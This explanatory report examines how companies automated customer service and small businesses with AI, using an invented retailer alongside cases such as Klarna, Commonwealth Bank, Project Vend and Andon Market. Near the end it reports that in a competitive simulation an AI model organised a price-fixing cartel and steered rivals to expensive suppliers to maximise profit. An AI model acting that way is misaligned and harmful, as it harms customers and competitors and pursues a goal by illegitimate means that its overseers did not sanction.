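Most agent actions are also easier to undo than a reply to a customer. In a separate sample of almost a million agent actions, mostly outside Claude Code, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible. One example was sending an email to a customer, and the retailer's desk sends 10,000 customer replies a week.

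### The Washington Post's podcasts

A test protects customers only if a bad result can stop the launch. On 10 December 2025 the *Washington Post* released Your Personal Podcast, a feature that uses AI to turn its journalism into personalised audio programmes. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025), a report for the news site Semafor, describes an internal review of tests in which testers rated the podcast's scripts as publishable or not. In three rounds, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed.

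Those figures probably overstate the number of serious errors. The testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, so that the company would get a full list of problems, and a single flaw may have been enough to fail one. But the review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much "without introducing more risk". The product review team still recommended release. It planned to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom and to warn listeners that the feature could make errors.

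Staff found errors within 48 hours of the launch. *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports mispronounced words, invented or misattributed quotes, and commentary that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's. Karen Pensiero, the *Post*'s head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us" in a message to staff. The newspaper kept the feature running. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reports a spokesperson's statement that the feature was a beta, or trial version, and that products launch fully only if they prove successful for customers.

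Releasing an imperfect trial version is normal in software, and it can work well for faults that users notice, such as an irritating voice. But listeners cannot tell that a quote is invented, so their reactions don't show whether a podcast is accurate. The trial was also open to every registered user of the mobile app from the first day, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. The beta label warned people about errors but did not limit how many people might hear them.

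The *Post* could have lowered the stakes by limiting the feature to its own staff, or by offering a few standard programmes that an editor could approve before release. Tani mentions no pass rate the scripts had to reach and nobody in the newsroom with the power to refuse. At the retailer, the equivalent would be to find 200 errors in a replay of 300 cases, then decide to send every reply automatically and fix the problems later. To prevent that, the retailer has to write down the limit of 15 errors before the test, and anyone who wants to override it should have to give the finance director a written reason.

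### Do easy cases predict costly ones?

The main objection to working in stages is that a system can perform well on easy cases and then fail on costly ones. The retailer partly addresses this by having employees grade refund drafts separately during replay, shadow mode and approval, so it never treats success on ordinary questions as evidence about refunds.

Refunds vary, so a hundred correct payments for headphones are little evidence of how well the model would handle a dispute over a $900 television. If only five claims a week exceed $500, the retailer needs 12 weeks to collect 60 cases and more than two years to collect 600, by which time the model will probably have changed. Testing the model on old claims would speed this up, though unusual cases would still be scarce.

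For such cases, approval may have to be permanent. Dayos, a business software company featured in IMDA's framework, sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm an error could do, whether staff can undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so its example shows that the arrangement is workable but not how accurate it is.

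Customers may also behave differently once payments are automatic. If word spreads that the bot pays any claim under $200, some people will make false claims for $199. Neither replay nor shadow mode can predict this, because nobody was trying to exploit the system when the retailer collected those cases. The retailer can watch for a rise in claims just below the cap and keep the daily limit in place, but it will learn how serious the problem is only after automatic payments begin.

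### Can employees take the work back?

A rollback also needs people with the time and skill to do the work. If the retailer goes back to having people approve all ordinary replies, it needs seven to eight full-time employees to check them. If it has to switch the AI off completely, it needs 33 people to handle 10,000 cases. At $30 an hour, the $4 cost of handling a case represents eight minutes of work, or 1,333 hours in total. A company that has already cut those jobs cannot carry out its rollback plan quickly. The next section describes some companies that reversed course after automating.

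Skills can fade even if the employees stay. IMDA warns that agents often take over the entry-level tasks that new staff learn from, and that a company may later find nobody can do a critical process by hand. At the retailer, employees would see only refunds and escalated cases, so new employees would have to start with problems like an angry customer's missing parcel without first practising on simple questions.

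The retailer could leave a random 5% of ordinary questions to people. That is 450 cases a week, at a cost of $1,800. These cases would give new employees practice and give the retailer a control group to compare with the bot. The 5% is a guess. IMDA recommends giving staff enough training and work exposure to keep their core skills but does not specify how much is enough.

Those 450 cases would take only 60 hours of staff time a week, so the employees handling them would be too few to take over all the bot's work in a full rollback. The retailer also needs a plan for working short-handed, such as answering refund and safety messages first and giving other customers a realistic reply time. It can test the plan by switching the bot off for one quiet afternoon and measuring the backlog. If employees need days to clear it, the retailer should hire or train more people before it automates anything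 else.

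## What happened at companies that automated further?

Some companies give their employees AI that suggests what to write, while others let the AI deal with customers or job applicants directly. Researchers have tested both arrangements by comparing people who got the AI with similar people who didn't. Most public claims about replacing whole teams with AI come from the companies themselves.

### Suggestions for support agents

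The best-known study of AI assistance is *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, released as a working paper in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. It covers employees who gave technical support to business customers by chat. During each chat, the AI suggested replies that the employee could use, edit or ignore.

The company introduced the tool in stages, so the economists could compare support agents who had it with those still waiting for it. The working paper covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in software businesses. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the tool resolved about 14% more issues an hour. The gain is 15% in the journal version of the working paper.

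New and less skilled employees gained the most, about 34% in the working paper, while the most experienced and skilled gained almost nothing. In the journal version, the best employees became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The economists found signs that the AI was spreading the better employees' methods to everyone else, which would explain why the better ones had little to gain.

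*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found a more limited benefit. AI assistance improved employees' interactions with customers but not the resolution of the underlying problems, and it disrupted the work of the top performers. Suggestions may help more in technical support chats, which are relatively long and complex, than in a short exchange about a parcel. The invented retailer could give suggestions to its new employees and let experienced ones turn them off.

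In both studies an employee still conducted the conversation, so neither shows what happens when nobody does.

### Debt collection calls

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers who phoned borrowers after a missed payment. The AI callers were substantially less effective at getting borrowers to repay. The study combined a randomised experiment with a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff that determines their treatment.

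Having people take over the calls six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than borrowers who had dealt only with people. They were also more likely to miss later payments. Choi and colleagues suggest that the AI was worse at getting borrowers to make promises they felt bound by. A borrower who tells a person "I'll pay on Friday" may be embarrassed to break the promise, but may not feel that way about a promise made to a machine.

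The lender may still have saved money. On a late payment of $500, 1% is $5, which could be less than several calls by human staff would cost. The cost of the later missed payments is harder to estimate, and a lender that measured only the first month would not see them.

The researchers followed borrowers for a year and their paper is dated March 2025, so the first calls can't have been made much later than early 2024. Current voice systems sound far more natural, but that would not necessarily make a promise feel more binding.

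### Job interviews

AI did much better in a task where people kept the final decision. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). In all three groups, human recruiters decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standardised test.

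Contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts, the AI interviews led to 12% more job offers among all applicants. They also led to 18% more applicants starting work and 17% more still being in the job after 30 days. The AI interviews apparently helped recruiters find more suitable applicants, but the last two increases are almost equal, so the share of new employees who stayed for a month hardly changed. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* similarly reports no significant difference in dismissals.

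eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters also took about twice as long to review the notes of an AI interview, and that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI, perhaps because they could get an earlier appointment.

PSG Global Solutions, the recruitment firm in the study, owned the AI agent and so had an interest in a good result. But Jabarian and Henkel set out their research questions and design in March 2025, in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, making it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards.

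Job applicants have good reason to answer questions fully, while a borrower who is short of money may want to end the call. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* describes AI agents as a way to collect information for a decision. A support desk could use one to ask a customer when her headphones broke and what she has already tried, before an employee decides on the refund.

### Klarna's AI assistant

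Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of replacing human agents with AI. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. In the announcement, reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the company equated this with the work of 700 full-time agents. It also claimed that customer satisfaction matched that of human agents, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11.

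Seven hundred full-time employees work about 112,000 hours a month, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Either most conversations were short, or Klarna assumed that an employee handles several chats at once.

Comparing two minutes with 11 may also overstate the time the AI saved. Suppose people used to spend five minutes on the easier two thirds of chats and 23 minutes on the rest, for an average of 11. If the AI took only the easier chats, it cut their length from five minutes to two. The announcement does not give separate times for easy and hard chats.

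In May 2025 Klarna said it had started hiring human agents again. According to Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges*, this followed customer dissatisfaction and a decline in service quality. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told the trade site CX Dive that customers had complained about generic answers and an AI agent that couldn't handle more complicated questions. She added that Klarna had laid off employees with valuable knowledge of the company.

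However, Klarna kept expanding the AI's work. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, claimed in November 2025 that the assistant had saved $60 million and was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, from the investment research site Sacra, gives a figure of more than 850 agents for early 2026. It also describes a test in which human agents, some recruited from Klarna's customers, log in when demand rises. Siemiatkowski has presented human service as a benefit for VIPs, with AI answering the easy questions. The trade site CX Today likewise describes a two-track approach, in which people handle cases that are high-stakes or need judgement.

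Klarna's renewed hiring is therefore better described as a correction than as a return to human service. Its position resembles that of the invented retailer after automating ordinary questions, except that Klarna appears to have cut staff before it knew which cases needed them.

All the figures for savings and satisfaction come from Klarna. According to CX Dive, the company also told investors that its customer service cost per transaction had fallen from $0.32 in the first quarter of 2023 to $0.19 in the first quarter of 2025. But that period began about a year before Klarna launched the assistant. The cost per transaction would also fall if customers made more purchases without asking more questions, even if every answer cost the same. Outside reports confirm that Klarna resumed hiring and that there were complaints, but not how many customers received a wrong answer or gave up.

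### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot that answered incoming calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said calls were rising, and that the bank was having to offer overtime and put team leaders on the phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal for not being open about the number of calls, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

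On 21 August the bank reversed the 45 cuts. In a statement to HRD (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*), it admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised and let the employees keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave. The Market Online reported that the bank was also reviewing its internal processes.

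The bank's admission covers the jobs but not the call figures. Each side's claim about those remains unconfirmed, and both could be right. For example, if a bot answers 2,000 calls a week but the weekly total rises by 3,000, employees have 1,000 more calls to answer than before.

Even the bank's own figure, a reduction of 2,000 calls a week, does not seem to justify cutting 45 jobs. That is about 44 calls per employee, which would free only a small part of their time, since each call would have to take more than 50 minutes to fill a 38-hour week. The employees may have had other duties, or the bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later.

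A company can avoid this mistake by waiting before it cuts jobs. If the hypothetical retailer's bot really reduces the work, overtime will fall and employees' queues will shorten. The retailer can track both for several months, including a holiday season, and leave jobs vacant when people resign instead of dismissing anyone.

### Project Vend

In the first phase of *Project Vend*, in 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a whole business, a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers over Slack. Employees of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner, stocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

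The shop lost money. When employees started asking for cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, the model quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into discounts and free goods. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

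For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company switched to newer models and made several other changes:

- The model could always see what the shop had paid for each item.
- It had to research the price and delivery time before making an offer.
- It could collect a customer's payment before ordering the goods.
- It could track customers and orders in a database.
- It still could not pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase.

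Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required research among the most effective changes. It raised prices and lengthened waits but made the offers more realistic. At the retailer, the equivalent would be software that blocks a refund offer until the model has retrieved the order and the current policy.

Adding an AI supervisor, a second agent that acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the supervisor also tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Both agents used the same underlying model, and Anthropic concluded that they shared many of the same weaknesses. A judge model can likewise share weaknesses with the model it grades.

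The experiment can't show how much each control contributed, because over the same months Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions, and the employees who shopped there grew tired of bargaining. The shop's agents also remained easy to mislead. Both were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that American law forbids such contracts.

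The system had become profitable among friendly customers, but reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* then tested it in their own newsroom, where customers set out to exploit it. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

### A shop with human employees

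Andon Labs then raised the stakes in April 2026 by opening Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna, which uses Anthropic's models. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000 and a credit card. Luna orders stock, sets prices and manages the human staff.

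After five months, about $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Sales had brought in about $20,000, roughly what it cost to run the AI. A book that normally sells for $25 was priced at $48.

The true loss is probably larger. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and the AI cost another $20,000. Subtracting both from the original budget plus sales leaves $62,500, which is barely more than the reported balance before counting wages or stock. Andon Labs may be paying some of these costs separately. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* instead reports a loss of $62,000 after four months.

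People also do much of the supervision. Luna wrote an attendance policy but did not apply it, even though one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its records for a policy, and Luna recommended dismissal. Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Software checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts staff if Luna breaks a rule. Even so, etailment reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

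The agent, Luna, approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close, according to Entrepreneur. One employee described having to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. Another, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

AI models do far better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Starting with $500, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 and Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. A real shop has to attract customers, and Andon Market had few. A Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona also has few customers. It records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in, as Tuutti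 (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

A high balance also doesn't show how the model made its money, so a company that judged an agent by profit alone could count price-fixing as success. Futurism reports that in a competitive version of the simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel to fix prices and directed competitors to expensive suppliers.

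### What a resolution rate leaves out

Companies often judge a support bot by its resolution rate, which some calculate as the share of conversations that end without a human agent stepping in. That share can include conversations in which the customer gives up, decides to phone instead or believes a wrong answer.

Suppose the invented retailer's system finishes 8,550 of the week's 9,000 ordinary questions without an employee and reports a resolution rate of 95%. The retailer then follows up on those cases and finds the following.

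| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The answer solved the problem | 7,110 |
| The customer came back within seven days with the same problem | 855 |
| The customer gave up | 450 |
| The customer believed a wrong answer | 135 |

The system solved 79% of the 9,000 questions, compared with the reported 95%. Having employees handle the 855 repeat contacts at $4 each would cost $3,420 a week, a tenth of the apparent $34,200 saving based on the reported rate. To find these cases, the retailer has to connect its chat records with its phone and email records. Otherwise, a customer who gives up on the bot and calls is counted once as a success and once as a new case.

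A fall in repeat contacts is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Klarna's reported 25% drop could mean that answers improved or that some dissatisfied customers stopped asking. Repeat contacts can conflict with customer ratings, as they did in Wang and colleagues' experiment on Taobao.

Refunds need watching for the same reason. In Project Vend, the AI supervisor reduced discounts but largely replaced them with refunds and store credits, so the discount figures alone would have made the business look stricter than it was. A bot can also reduce complaints by paying doubtful claims, or reduce refunds by discouraging valid ones. The retailer can tell whether either is happening by checking a random sample of accepted and refused claims against the order records.

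Customer retention reflects some of the harm that nobody reports. For example, the shopper who wrongly believes she can't return her headphones may buy her next pair elsewhere. Such effects take time to appear, as they did among the borrowers the AI had called first.

The retailer leaves a random 5% of ordinary questions to employees, so it can measure retention by comparing those customers with the ones the bot served. Suppose 40% of customers normally buy again within six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 38%, the retailer needs about 4,900 customers in the employee group. At 450 cases a week, it would collect them in about 11 weeks, then wait six months for the results.

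### Which tasks suited automation?

The AI did best when it collected information or used facts it could look up, and when someone else could catch its mistakes. This was true of the job interviews and of the second phase of Project Vend while customers acted in good faith. It was probably also true of Klarna's routine questions, although that evidence comes from Klarna itself. Results were worse when success depended on a borrower keeping a promise, when customers tried to exploit the system, or when an agent had to apply the same rule for months.

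For the retailer, questions about delivery times belong in the first group. A disputed refund is more like the second, because the customer may have a reason to mislead the system and the reply commits the company to pay.

These cases are too few to show which feature matters most. The interviews differed from the debt calls in the technology, the motives of the people involved and the role left to humans, and any of these could explain the better result. Commonwealth Bank's reversal may reflect its staff planning more than the quality of its bot.

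Selective reporting weakens the comparison further. Suppose 20 companies introduce bots that have no effect on customer satisfaction, and chance typically moves each company's measured score up or down by five points. On average, the luckiest of the 20 would measure a gain of about nine points. If only that company issues a press release, readers will wrongly conclude that bots greatly improve satisfaction.

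The public also hears about only some of the failures. Commonwealth Bank's staff had a union that could challenge the bank's figures, while a company without one might quietly restore the jobs or leave customers waiting. Project Vend became well known partly because its mistakes were funny, and Andon Labs, which sells a platform for running businesses with AI agents, benefits from the attention. The randomised studies are more reliable because they compared similar groups and reported an unfavourable result for debt collection as well as a favourable one for interviews. But each study needed a business's consent, and businesses that expect a bad result are less likely to give it.
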